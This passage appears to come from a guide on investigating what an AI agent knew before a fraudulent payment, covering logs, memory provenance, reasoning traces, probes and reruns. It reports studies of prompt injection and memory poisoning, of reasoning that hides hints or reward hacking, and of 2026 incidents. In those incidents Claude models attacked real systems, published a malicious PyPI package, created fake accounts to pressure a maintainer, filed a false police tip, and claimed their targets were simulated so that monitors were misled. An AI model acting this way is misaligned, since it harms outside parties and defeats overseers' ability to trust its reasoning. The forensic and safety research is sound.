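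| …4471 | 10 Jan 2024 | 1 March 2026 | 5 March 2026, 10:15 | (open) |
| …7730 | 1 March 2026 | (open) | 5 March 2026, 10:15 | (open) |

The correction leaves the first row in place and only closes it. To find out what the agent would have got from this table at the moment of payment, an investigator asks for the row that covers 14:32 on both time scales:

```sql
SELECT account FROM supplier_accounts
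WHERE supplier = 'S-118'
  AND valid_from <= '2026-03-03 14:32'
  AND (valid_to IS NULL OR valid_to > '2026-03-03 14:32')
  AND recorded_at <= '2026-03-03 14:32'
  AND (superseded_at IS NULL OR superseded_at > '2026-03-03 14:32');
```

The query returns the account ending in 4471. If the investigator changes the time in the last two conditions to today, it returns 7730, the account the supplier was really using on 3 March. A reviewer who saw only the second result might fault the agent for failing to find a number that was not in the table at the time. The agent can fairly be faulted for not running one query that would have returned 4471, which did not match the account in the email.

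*TOKI* (2026), a design for agents' long-term memory, builds the same kind of "as of" query on a feature of the 2011 SQL database standard. Other memory systems are starting to keep both periods. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), an update closes the old version and adds a new one, and a deletion closes a version rather than erasing it. The design in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) also stores, for each fact, a pointer to the one it replaced and the identifiers of its source conversations.

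In the graph-based store, an investigator can trust transaction time more than valid time, because the database sets the transaction time itself, while the calling software supplies the valid time. For example, the company wrote the policy page on 4 March, but its author could have headed it "effective from 1 March". The ban's valid time would then cover the payment, even though its transaction time would show that it was not recorded until the day after the payment.

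Most agents' memories are probably not this well kept. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on persistent memory, found 88 works on tracing an action back to the stored records behind it, and judged the coverage sparse and shallow. If a system never stored where its entries came from, a reviewer can inspect only their current values. Backups can fill part of the gap, but a nightly backup cannot show how the memory differed between 14:32 and 16:00 on the same day.

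### What counts as accessible

An agent's accessible set is everything it could have found before it acted. An item belongs to the set if it meets four conditions.

- It existed at the time, in a form that a tool could return.
- The agent's permissions covered it at the time.
- The agent had a working tool that could fetch it.
- Finding it would have cost no more than the decision justified.

An investigator can settle the first three from records. The fourth is a judgement, but the investigator can base it on how many calls the agent would have needed, how long they would have taken, and what they would have cost. It also depends on whether anything in the context gave the agent a reason to look. One more query is a trivial amount of work to check a €48,000 payment to a new account, but reading every email from the past year is not. This judgement doesn't settle whether a court would count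 accessible information as knowledge.

| Item | Existed by 14:32 | Permission | Tool | Cost of looking | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C. Fraud notice | Yes | Yes | Document search | Another search, or a longer list of results | Obtainable, but not returned |
| D. Old account number | Yes | Yes | Supplier table | One query | Obtainable, but never requested |
| E. Officer's note | Yes | No | None that could open the folder | Does not arise | Not obtainable |
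| F. Policy page | No | Does not arise | Does not arise | Does not arise | Not in existence |

Each entry needs its own evidence, and small details can change the finding. The date of the fraud notice is one such detail. OpenAI's service indexes files in the background, so a document uploaded at 11:00 becomes searchable a little later. Deletions also lag, so text from a removed file can still appear in results for a short time. The investigator needs to know when the index changed, and the upload and deletion times don't show that exactly.

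It is harder to determine how easily the agent could have found the notice. An investigator who searches for "fraud warning changed bank details" will probably find it at once, but only someone who already knows what to look for would choose those words. A fairer test is to rerun the agent's own query with the limit raised from ten results to 20, then try a few queries that other staff write using only the invoice and the email. If most of those queries return the notice, the agent could have found it easily.

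To determine whether the agent could have read the officer's note, the investigator needs the folder's permissions as they stood on 3 March. The company may well have tightened or loosened them after the incident. A denied request in the folder's access log would be the best evidence that the agent lacked access, but the log won't contain one if the agent never tried to open the folder. The investigator also has to look for copies, because the agent could still have found the note if the officer had attached it to an email in a mailbox the agent could search.

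An agent may be unable to use a tool on its list. Anthropic's web search lets a company restrict searches to certain sites and cap the number of searches in a turn, and failed searches count towards the cap. An agent could therefore have a search tool in its context but no searches left. A default OpenTelemetry log may not even show which tools the agent had. The record that Vispute and Kadam propose includes the agent's permissions, but it is designed to cover what entered the context, not what the agent could have queried. To work out what the agent could have accessed, an investigator would still have to examine the state of the company's other systems.

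### Proving that the agent never looked

In the case of the old account number, the important fact is that the agent never queried the supplier table. A log can prove this only if it would have recorded the query. The agent's own record of tool calls is the natural place to start, but it could miss a query made through a script the agent had written or through a sub-agent with a separate log.

The database's own query log is better evidence, because it covers every route into the table. If the agent shared an account with other software, a query under that account might have come from any of the programs using it, but if there were no queries at all, the agent made none. The investigator should check that the log was running that day, for example by finding other queries in it from before and after the payment. Even a running log can be incomplete. In 2025, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft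 Fixes Copilot Audit Records* described a flaw that let Copilot use a file without the audit record naming it.

To find such holes, Vispute and Kadam suggest placing recorders around the agent where it exchanges messages with tools, runs commands, and changes files. The agent can read these recordings but can't alter them. After each session, a script compares them with the steps the agent reported, looking for calls that appear in only one of the two and for details that differ. In their example, an agent reported searching the Montreal region, but its request was for Ashburn, so someone who relied on its report would conclude that it had checked Montreal.

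If an account number is missing from the context, that also does not prove the agent never looked for it. The query might have failed with an error, timed out, or returned an empty list because someone had mistyped the supplier's name. An agent that tried to check and found the database broken made a different mistake from one that did not try, and the company needs a different fix. If the log keeps only successful results, nobody can tell these cases apart.

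A log that covers failures can still record them incorrectly. When Anthropic's web search fails, the reply has the standard web code for success, with the error message inside. A search that works but finds nothing returns an empty list. Software that records only the code would log failed, empty and useful searches the same way. OpenTelemetry requires an error type, such as "timeout", when an operation fails, but the query text is optional, so the default record may show that a search failed without including the query.

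In *Evals API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that every logged file search contained the words "File search results:" followed by nothing, whether or not the search had worked. The developer could still guess which searches had worked from the size of the prompts, which were more than 10,000 tokens when documents had arrived and about 3,000 when they had not.

The opposite error is to assume that the model saw everything a tool returned. With newer versions of Anthropic's search, the model can write code that filters the results before they enter its context. The company can also choose to leave the unfiltered results out of the response it receives. If the fraud notice had been a web page in the third search result, this code could have removed it, and the investigator would need the code and its output to find out whether it did.

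### Linking the payment to its source

Once the investigator knows which records the agent had, the next task is to find out which of them supplied the fraudulent account number. This is difficult, and it is very tempting to guess. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models perform this task when they act as the investigator.

The researchers used saved runs of agents in AgentDojo Banking, a simulated bank for testing whether planted instructions can hijack an agent. Before every tool call, the software had prompted the agent to write a short account and list the inputs it was relying on, using labels such as "in-3". The researchers selected 96 runs by a fixed rule, and 64 contained a suitable action. In each of those 64, they picked one value, such as the account number a payment went to, and asked three questions.

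1. Does the value appear in the user's own request?
2. Which earlier records from outside contain it?
3. Which of those records did the agent cite?

The answer to the second question is the set H of records that contain the value, found by exact text matching. For the third question, let B be the set of labels the agent cited, and let m be the table that maps each label to a record. The answer is H ∩ m(B), the records that contain the value and that the agent cited. Without m, nobody can determine this set, even if the answer seems obvious.

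In one case, an agent read a bill that gave the recipient's account as UK12345678901234567890, then sent money to that account and cited "in-3" as its basis. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same evidence twice, once without a table linking "in-3" to the bill and once with it. Both versions left out the user's request, so the right answer to the first question was that the evidence did not settle it. Both versions answered the second question, because they showed the account number in the bill. The payment confirmation also contained the number, but it came too late to be a source. The third question was which source the agent had cited, and only the version with the table answered it. Claude named the bill both times, but without the table its correct answer was a guess.

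In 28 of the 64 cases, answering the third question required the table. The results for those cases follow, with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a simple program included for comparison.

| Reader | Table supplied | Supported answers | Rightly declined to answer | Unsupported claims | Unsupported claims that were correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet | No | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
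| Luna | No | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Luna | Yes | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Program | No | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Program | Yes | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet read well enough without the table to answer the second question correctly in all 64 cases. Its mistake was to treat a plausible source as an established one. Of its 26 guesses, 22 were right, but an investigator who lacks the table can't tell those from the four that were wrong. Asking a second model is not a safe check, because in 11 of the 64 cases both models made the same unsupported claim and both happened to be right.

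Supplying the table raised the number of justified answers to the third question, across all 64 cases, from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. If the researchers had only counted answers that matched the full record, the improvement would have looked slight, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna. Each model still got 15 cases wrong when it had all the information it needed. The program, which only matched text and looked up labels, was right in all 64 cases with or without the table, so there seems to be little reason to use a language model for this particular job.

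The study's cases come from only 13 tasks in one simulated bank, each model answered once per version, and no human investigators took part. The tables were missing because the researchers removed them, so the results don't show how often real logs lack them. The problem also occurs outside the laboratory. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the search tools of four large vendors and finds that the model itself generates the citations, with no tamper-evident link to the source.

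For the accounts agent, a program would search every record from before the payment for the fraudulent account number. It should ignore spaces and punctuation, since an exact match would miss a number that the agent had copied without its spaces. The records also need to be in order, and clock times may be too coarse for this when several tools run at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends numbering the messages in sequence and recording which version of each stored item was in use. If the search found the number in both the email and the 13:00 summary, the investigator should report both as possible sources, unless the agent had cited one of them by a label that can be matched to its source using the log. Even a properly recorded citation would not show that the email changed the agent's decision, which requires a different kind of test.

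### Tracing malicious content to where it came in

Content may have entered the system somewhere other than the record that supplied it to the agent. An attacker can plant a false statement in an agent's memory or document store, and the agent may retrieve it weeks later in a session that looks normal. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, built a tool called Origin to find the "compromise entry point", which they define as the function call that first brought the malicious content into the application. They identify the call by its name, source file and line number.

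The paper's opening example is GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports. One of its reports, on whether Nvidia's share price was rising, contained false information. An analyst could use the activity log to rule out a model error and manipulated web pages, which left the user's own document collection as the possible source. But the log described the agent's actions only in general terms and did not record individual function calls. An automatic analysis of the source code listed 1,895 calls that could have let in untrusted content. Comparing the code with the log eliminated those that could not have run, leaving 1,518, which would take hours to check by hand.

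Origin narrows the list by working out what each part of the code is for. It first traces how data could flow from every function call through the program's variables. Developers then label the functions that deal with outside sources, such as web pages, or internal ones, such as memory. These functions made up between 2% and 9% of all functions in the five applications tested. A set of rules then uses the labels to sort the functions into those that receive input, those that plan and act, those that recall stored information, and those that assemble the prompt.

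The analyst can then use these groups to ask, for example, whether recalled information can reach the prompt and whether the prompt can affect an action. Origin returns only the parts of the program on such a path. In the tests, these parts contained between 6% and 36% of the variables in the full graph. The analyst picks a likely start and end point from this smaller graph, and a second query lists the possible routes between them.

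Cai and colleagues tried this on eight attacks against five open-source applications, and each time narrowed the candidates to the one correct entry point. Five attacks took two queries each, and the other three took four because they had two stages. In one of the two-stage attacks, an attacker sent a chat message to an assistant called Quivr, which stored it in its chat history and later retrieved it while talking to someone else. The analyst traced each stage separately and saw that both routes went through the same table of past chats, so the entry point was the function that received the attacker's message. Three existing code-analysis tools failed to confirm the route in 23 of 24 attempts, even when the researchers gave them the correct start and end points.

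Eight attacks is a small number, and the researchers ran the case studies themselves. The bigger limitation is that Origin is meant for applications whose source code fixes the order of the steps. It doesn't cover agents such as OpenClaw, where the model decides what to do next, unless the malicious content enters before the model's loop begins and does its damage after the loop ends. Origin identifies a place in the code, so it can lead to the poisoned document only if the program logged what it loaded there. Otherwise, it can at most suggest where to add a log entry for next time.

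The accounts agent chooses its own steps, so the investigator would have to trace the account number backwards through the logs. If the earliest record that contains it is the supplier's email, the number came in through the mail tool on 3 March. But if it appears in a memory file that the agent wrote on 20 February, someone had planted it before the email arrived, and the investigator would have to find out what the agent was reading during the February session.

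## What the agent's reasoning and explanations show about what it knew

An investigator can recover every word of the 14:32 context and still not know whether the model registered the odd sender address. The agent has usually left writing that bears on this. It may have reasoned in text before it paid, given a reason along with the payment, and answered questions once the company noticed the loss. The model wrote each piece under different conditions, and some of it deserves much more trust than the rest.

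### Before the action, with it, and afterwards

Suppose the accounts agent left these pieces of text.

- At 14:31, in its reasoning trace: "New bank details in the supplier's email. Invoice nine days overdue. Pay today."
- At 14:32, in a field of the payment tool called "reason": "Paid to updated account as supplier requested."
- On 5 March, when the finance director asked why it had paid: "I noticed that the sender's address was unusual, but I judged the request to be legitimate."

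The reasoning trace is the best of these. The model wrote it before making the payment, so nothing that happened afterward could have influenced it. The trace could also have influenced the payment, because every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one.

The "reason" field is a message to whoever reads the payment record, and the model may have written just what such records usually contain. A model writes a tool request from beginning to end, so if this field comes after the account number and the amount, the model wrote both before giving a reason for them. It is better to ask for the explanation first. In the simulated bank that Yun and colleagues studied, the software asked the agent for a short explanation and its sources before each tool call.

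The answer of 5 March is the most detailed but the least reliable. A model retains nothing between calls, so it had no memory of the decision. The software sent it a new context, containing whatever remained of the session followed by the director's question, and the model generated a plausible reply. It may have first picked out the odd address on 5 March, because asking about a payment that went wrong strongly prompts a model to look for a warning sign. If the company gave the same transcript to a competitor's model and asked why "you" made the payment, that model would probably give an equally fluent explanation, even though it hadn't made the payment.

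The new context may also lack information that the old one had, because the software may have compacted the session again or dropped the reasoning trace. The provider may have replaced the model too. The director's answer is still a useful lead, because it gives the investigator a reason to look at the sender's address and search the 14:31 trace for any mention of it.

### What providers release

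Whether the investigator can read the 14:31 reasoning depends on the provider. In 2025, DeepSeek's interface returned the full reasoning text, and a company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can always save it. Anthropic's Claude 4 models returned a summary written by a separate model, together with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. OpenAI did not return the raw reasoning, but offered a summary on request and could supply an encrypted version for the customer to send back in later calls. Google offered summaries for Gemini, along with encrypted "thought signatures". Providers change these arrangements between models, so an investigator should work from the saved response and the documentation for the model in use on 3 March.

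The full text of a reasoning trace lets an investigator search for a specific detail and see the order in which the model wrote things, including ideas it dropped. The most revealing remark in a long trace may be half a sentence that the model then rejected.

A summary is likely to omit that kind of remark. If the accounts agent wrote 2,000 tokens about due dates and one line about the sender's domain, a fair summary could mention only the due dates. The wording is also not the agent's own. A phrase such as "verified the supplier's details" might greatly overstate what the agent wrote, so an investigator shouldn't rely on it.

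Encrypted reasoning shows that the model reasoned at that point in the session, but only the provider can read it. The company should still keep the encrypted item and promptly ask the provider whether it can decrypt it or has a readable copy. The reasoning token count also helps a little. Providers generally bill for reasoning, so a count of zero would mean there is no hidden trace to look for.

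### Whether reasoning names what shaped the answer

Even a full trace may omit the information that changed the agent's decision. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1.

1. They gave the model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
2. They gave it the same question with a hint that pointed to a particular option. In some cases the hint was a user's opinion. In others it was an answer in the file's metadata, or a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.
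3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, since the hint had probably caused the switch.
4. They checked whether the reasoning acknowledged using the hint.

On average, Claude acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For hints that involved something improper, such as unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. Both models also acknowledged hints less often on the harder of the two question sets. Claude's traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the reason for the omissions.

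Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn full marks with wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

Planted hints are artificial, and a model can use one without working anything out. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for the same problem in ordinary questions. They asked models comparison questions, such as whether one river is longer than another, and then asked again with the two items swapped. A consistent model answers yes to one version and no to the other. Sometimes a model systematically answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave reasoning for each answer that looked sound on its own. That reasoning did not mention the most likely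 cause of the answers, a bias towards yes or no on that kind of question.

This pattern appeared in 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Claude Haiku 3.5. It was much rarer in stronger models, at 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

The last figure and the 25% for the same model have different denominators, so they don't contradict each other. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where they already knew that something had swayed the model. Arcuschin and colleagues counted all their question pairs, most of which probably contained nothing that would sway it. The hint experiments are closer to an investigator's situation after an incident, when the investigator has a specific piece of information and suspects that it mattered.

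### Reasoning that leaves no text

None of the calculation a model does before writing each token appears in the trace, and some of it can amount to several steps of reasoning. The frontier models that Calderon and colleagues tested could recall most of the facts without writing any reasoning first, so a model can use the idea that changed bank details often signal fraud without writing it down.

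In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study led by Wang, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. If this trend continues, a short trace from a new model will reveal less about what the model took into account than the same trace from an older one.

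### What a mention and an omission are worth

A trace is therefore much better evidence that the model had represented a fact, meaning that the fact was somewhere in its internal calculations, than that it had not. If the accounts agent had written at 14:31 that the sender's domain ended in ".co" when the supplier's ends in ".com", there would be little doubt that the model had represented the difference. The trace it did write doesn't mention the domain, but that is very weak evidence that the model hadn't represented the difference.

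The hint experiments allow a rough calculation. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that the sender's address did or did not influence the agent's reasoning. Suppose also that an agent mentions an influence 25% of the time when there was one, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, and wrongly mentions it 1% of the time when there was none. The second figure is an assumption. Bayes' rule then gives:

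- P(influence | mention) = (0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 96%
- P(influence | no mention) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 43%

A mention raises the investigator's estimate from 50% to near certainty, while an omission lowers it only to 43%. The exact numbers shouldn't be applied to an accounts agent running a different model on a different task, but the gap between the two effects would remain under any reasonable change to the inputs.

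Mentions in the agent's reasoning also need careful reading. A model might write "check for fraud" about any invoice, but a detail that appears only in the email must have come from the email. An agent's claim to have done something doesn't show that it did, so the claim has to be checked against the tool records. Statements of belief are the hardest to assess, particularly when the belief would excuse what the agent did next. Anthropic had to deal with several of these in 2026.

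### Did the models take the sites to be real?

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed cases in which Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the disclosure at length, describes one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It came to a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case". It added that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

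Anthropic had the text of the tip and the instructions, which prohibited the model from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police could confirm the submission independently. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the website's own records, marked as spam.

It is a separate question whether the model believed the form was live and would reach a detective. Anthropic concluded that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", and added that its view might change with further analysis. The tip gives this reading some support, because the model asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty. However, the empty fields also fit an agent that was obeying the rule about personal data. Anthropic's conclusion is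 about the model's purpose and leaves open what the model had registered about the website, since a model could produce example content while having every indication that the form was real.

In some other cases, the agent's actions are better evidence of what it knew than any explanation. Bot Mutiny describes how Claude Mythos Preview, unable to reach a tool hosted by a university, found a script on the server that would return any file. The model used the script to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code, and exploited it to run commands. It could hardly have done this without knowing about the flaw, whatever its reasoning trace contained. Its actions are much weaker evidence of whether it had registered that it was not supposed to be on the server.

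Anthropic had good reason to hedge, because it had recently been too confident about a similar question. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. Anthropic first said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation, as the models had written in their reasoning. It withdrew this explanation in September after a longer investigation, acknowledging that the models' statements had not been enough to support firm conclusions about their beliefs.

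The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into a real security vendor's database. The model mostly described its surroundings as simulated, but early on it remarked that the protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". One step later, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

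Anthropic used several methods to test how reliable this stated belief was. In some, it cut the transcript off at a chosen point, inserted a question, and had the model answer. This is a better way to question an agent than the finance director's because the context ends before the outcome, but the answers still varied enormously.

| What Anthropic examined | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning during the incident | Clearly treated incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet in three places, about 1% of the total |
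| The same tool outputs, each shown alone to a separate copy of the model | Judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems |
| Questions soon after the model committed to the upload | Up to about 88% of answers acknowledged a possible real-world impact |
| Questions after the first compaction | Almost none did |
| Questions after the second compaction | About 40% did at first, settling around 30% |
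| Questions with no promise of privacy | 13% acknowledged possible harm |
| The same questions, described as a private note | 27% did |

The second row is the most useful to an investigator because it shows that the model had enough evidence and ability to recognise a real system. Missing information or lack of ability therefore cannot explain its statements about a simulation. Anthropic attributes them to biased reasoning, in which the model, once committed to a plan, interpreted each new piece of evidence in a way that let it continue.

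The compaction results cast doubt on whether interviewing the agent can settle a case. The model's answers changed abruptly when software rewrote its context, although nothing in the outside world had changed. Its answers also depended on the wording of the question, and "What's going on?" often produced a different response from asking whether the model was connected to the real internet.

Pressing the model did not help much either. At about the point where it had remarked on the real internet, Anthropic asked the model how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less. Across all the cases where the model admitted some chance of harm and was then asked this question, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7%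 of the time. Anthropic points out that two contradictory answers cannot both be honest reports, but it found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Two other models in the same investigation left traces that are easier to interpret. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that its target was a real company, but attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. This trace is strong evidence that the model knew the company was real, because it had nothing to gain from inventing a fact that made its conduct look worse. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real, and concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and immediately stopped the attack. The timing is some sign that the belief affected its behaviour, although when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points, it usually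 carried on attacking.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also had an incident while testing Mythos 5 in July. This time the internet access was deliberate. The model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs.

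AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers. They advise people who test models to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model claims in its reasoning that everything is simulated.

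The same caution should apply to the accounts agent. If its trace had read "this looks like a test invoice, so paying is harmless", the company would have an attractive explanation but little reason to accept it. Automated reviewers can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. A reviewer could guard against this by deciding what the agent's inputs and actions suggest before reading its reasoning.

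### Looking inside the model

Item G is the knowledge, stored in the model's weights, that changed bank details often signal fraud. It is the hardest item to establish from text, because a correct answer to a later question about it does not show that the idea was active when the model processed the invoice at 14:32. Investigators can look for evidence that it was active with a probe, a small program that checks for signs of a concept in the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it reads and writes.

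To build one, a researcher runs the model on many texts, some in which fraud is an issue and some in which it is not, and saves the activations. The simplest kind of probe then learns a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* that separate the two groups. For a new set of activations **h**, it calculates

*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. A high value means that the activations resemble those from the fraud examples.

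This requires the model's weights, which a company that rents a closed model does not have. Companies seldom save activations, but someone with the weights can closely approximate them by running the recorded text through the model again, if the record includes the full context and the unsummarised reasoning. For most commercial agents, only the provider could do this. A company that ran an open-weight model could do it itself or hire someone.

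In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes to recognise when an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, was being deceptive. When they set the threshold so that the probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. The researchers still judged this performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

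Those figures would not transfer to a fraud probe, which would face a harder test than ordinary chat. It would have to distinguish emails that made the model think of fraud from emails that merely discussed bank accounts. An investigator should therefore test it on genuine notices of changed bank details. If the probe flags the 14:32 call, that is substantial evidence if it flags only one in a hundred genuine notices, but almost none if it flags 40. Even an accurate probe would show only that the idea of fraud was present, not that it affected the payment, just as a model can register the need for a tool without calling it.

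Anthropic tried two newer tools on its incidents. One describes the model's activations in a paragraph of ordinary language, which can include false details. The other measures how closely the activations resemble those that typically come before a given word, so it can only return single words with scores. Anthropic treats a result as meaningful when both tools indicate the same idea. For Mythos 5, the tools gave weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state reflected. Even with full access to the model, Anthropic put more trust in the written reasoning and follow-up answers, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

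Without access to the weights, the company can use the test in which Anthropic showed each tool output to a separate copy of the model. It would give the supplier's email, and nothing else from the session, to the same version of the model many times and ask whether the message looked genuine. If nearly every copy pointed out the sender's address and the changed account, the company could say that the email and the model's training were enough for the model to recognise the fraud. It still could not say that the agent had recognised the fraud before it paid.

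## Running the decision again

An investigator can recover the accounts agent's context, search results and reasoning and still not know whether the missing warning affected the payment. Running the agent again might show whether it did, but people use the word "replay" for at least four operations, and two of them never call the model.

| Method | What runs | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
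|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Nothing | What the agent received and did, as far as the log goes | What it would have done otherwise |
| Recorded replay | The software around the model, fed with saved model and tool outputs | That the software turns those outputs into this payment | How the model came to choose it |
| Live rerun | The model and the software, with the same inputs | How often the agent pays in this situation | Why it paid on 3 March |
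| Rerun with one item changed | The same, with one difference | How much the item changes that frequency | Whether the item decided this payment |

The company can investigate what happened on 3 March by reading the record or using recorded replay. Both kinds of rerun test what the agent tends to do. If the agent refuses to pay in a rerun, it still paid the €48,000 on 3 March, and the refusal is no reason to doubt the log.

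### Chance, rounding and other people's requests

The plainest reason for a different result is that software usually picks each token partly at random. The model gives every possible next token a score *z*, and at temperature *T* the probability of token *i* is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

Suppose the accounts agent is about to write either "pay" or "phone", and "pay" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1 it writes "pay" 73% of the time, and at 0.5, 88% of the time. At temperature 0 the software always picks the word with the highest score, so the same context should produce the same text every time.

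Running the decision again often doesn't give the same result, because the model's scores for possible next tokens shift slightly between runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, because each sum is rounded back down to 1230, but 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240, because 1238 is rounded up.

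- For (a + b) + c, the machine rounds 1234 to 1230, adds 4, and rounds to 1230 again.
- For a + (b + c), it adds 4 and 4 to get 8, then rounds 1238 to 1240.

Real chips keep more digits but have the same weakness. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). A computer evaluates this as 0, but it gets 0.1 if it does the subtraction first.

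A model computes each token's score through an enormous number of additions. Changing their order usually changes the score too little to matter, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Each token then becomes input for the next, so one different token can change the rest of the text.

The order of the additions changes because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, which a customer can neither see nor control. In principle, the accounts agent's payment could have depended on how many other customers were using the same model at 14:32. The usual explanation is that a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is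 mostly wrong. When its researchers ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, every bit of the result was the same each time.

### A thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

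The researchers then rewrote the three operations in the model that add up long lists of numbers, so that each adds in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts came out identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix, and 42 after some improvement.

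The model only had to write an essay, but the pattern carries over to agents. Rounding matters where the model is nearly undecided. Longer runs contain more of these points, and an agent that makes hundreds of calls reaches a great many. An investigator who restarts the accounts agent at 14:31 is therefore more likely to see the original behaviour than one who restarts it at 09:00, but the investigator must then take everything the agent did that morning as given.

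### What else has changed since 3 March

The same calculation can give different results on another chip or software version. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, or retire it. Once a closed model is retired, nobody outside the provider can rerun the agent, and testing the model's successor shows only how the successor behaves. A company that ran an open-weight model can avoid losing access by keeping a copy of the weights.

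The agent's surroundings change too. Suppose the company reruns the agent on 10 March with that day's date and tools. The invoice that was nine days overdue is now sixteen days overdue, which could make the agent more inclined to pay. But the supplier table now holds the corrected account number, and a search may return the policy page that bans such payments. The agent might well refuse, for reasons that did not exist on 3 March. A fair rerun needs the original date and tool outputs.

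The software may also assemble the context differently each time. OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that its agents service now compacts conversations in the background by default. If the session continues while the summary is being prepared, small differences in timing could presumably change which call first uses it. The same update lets a company change an agent's tools during a session and adds an optional setting that periodically gives the model the current time.

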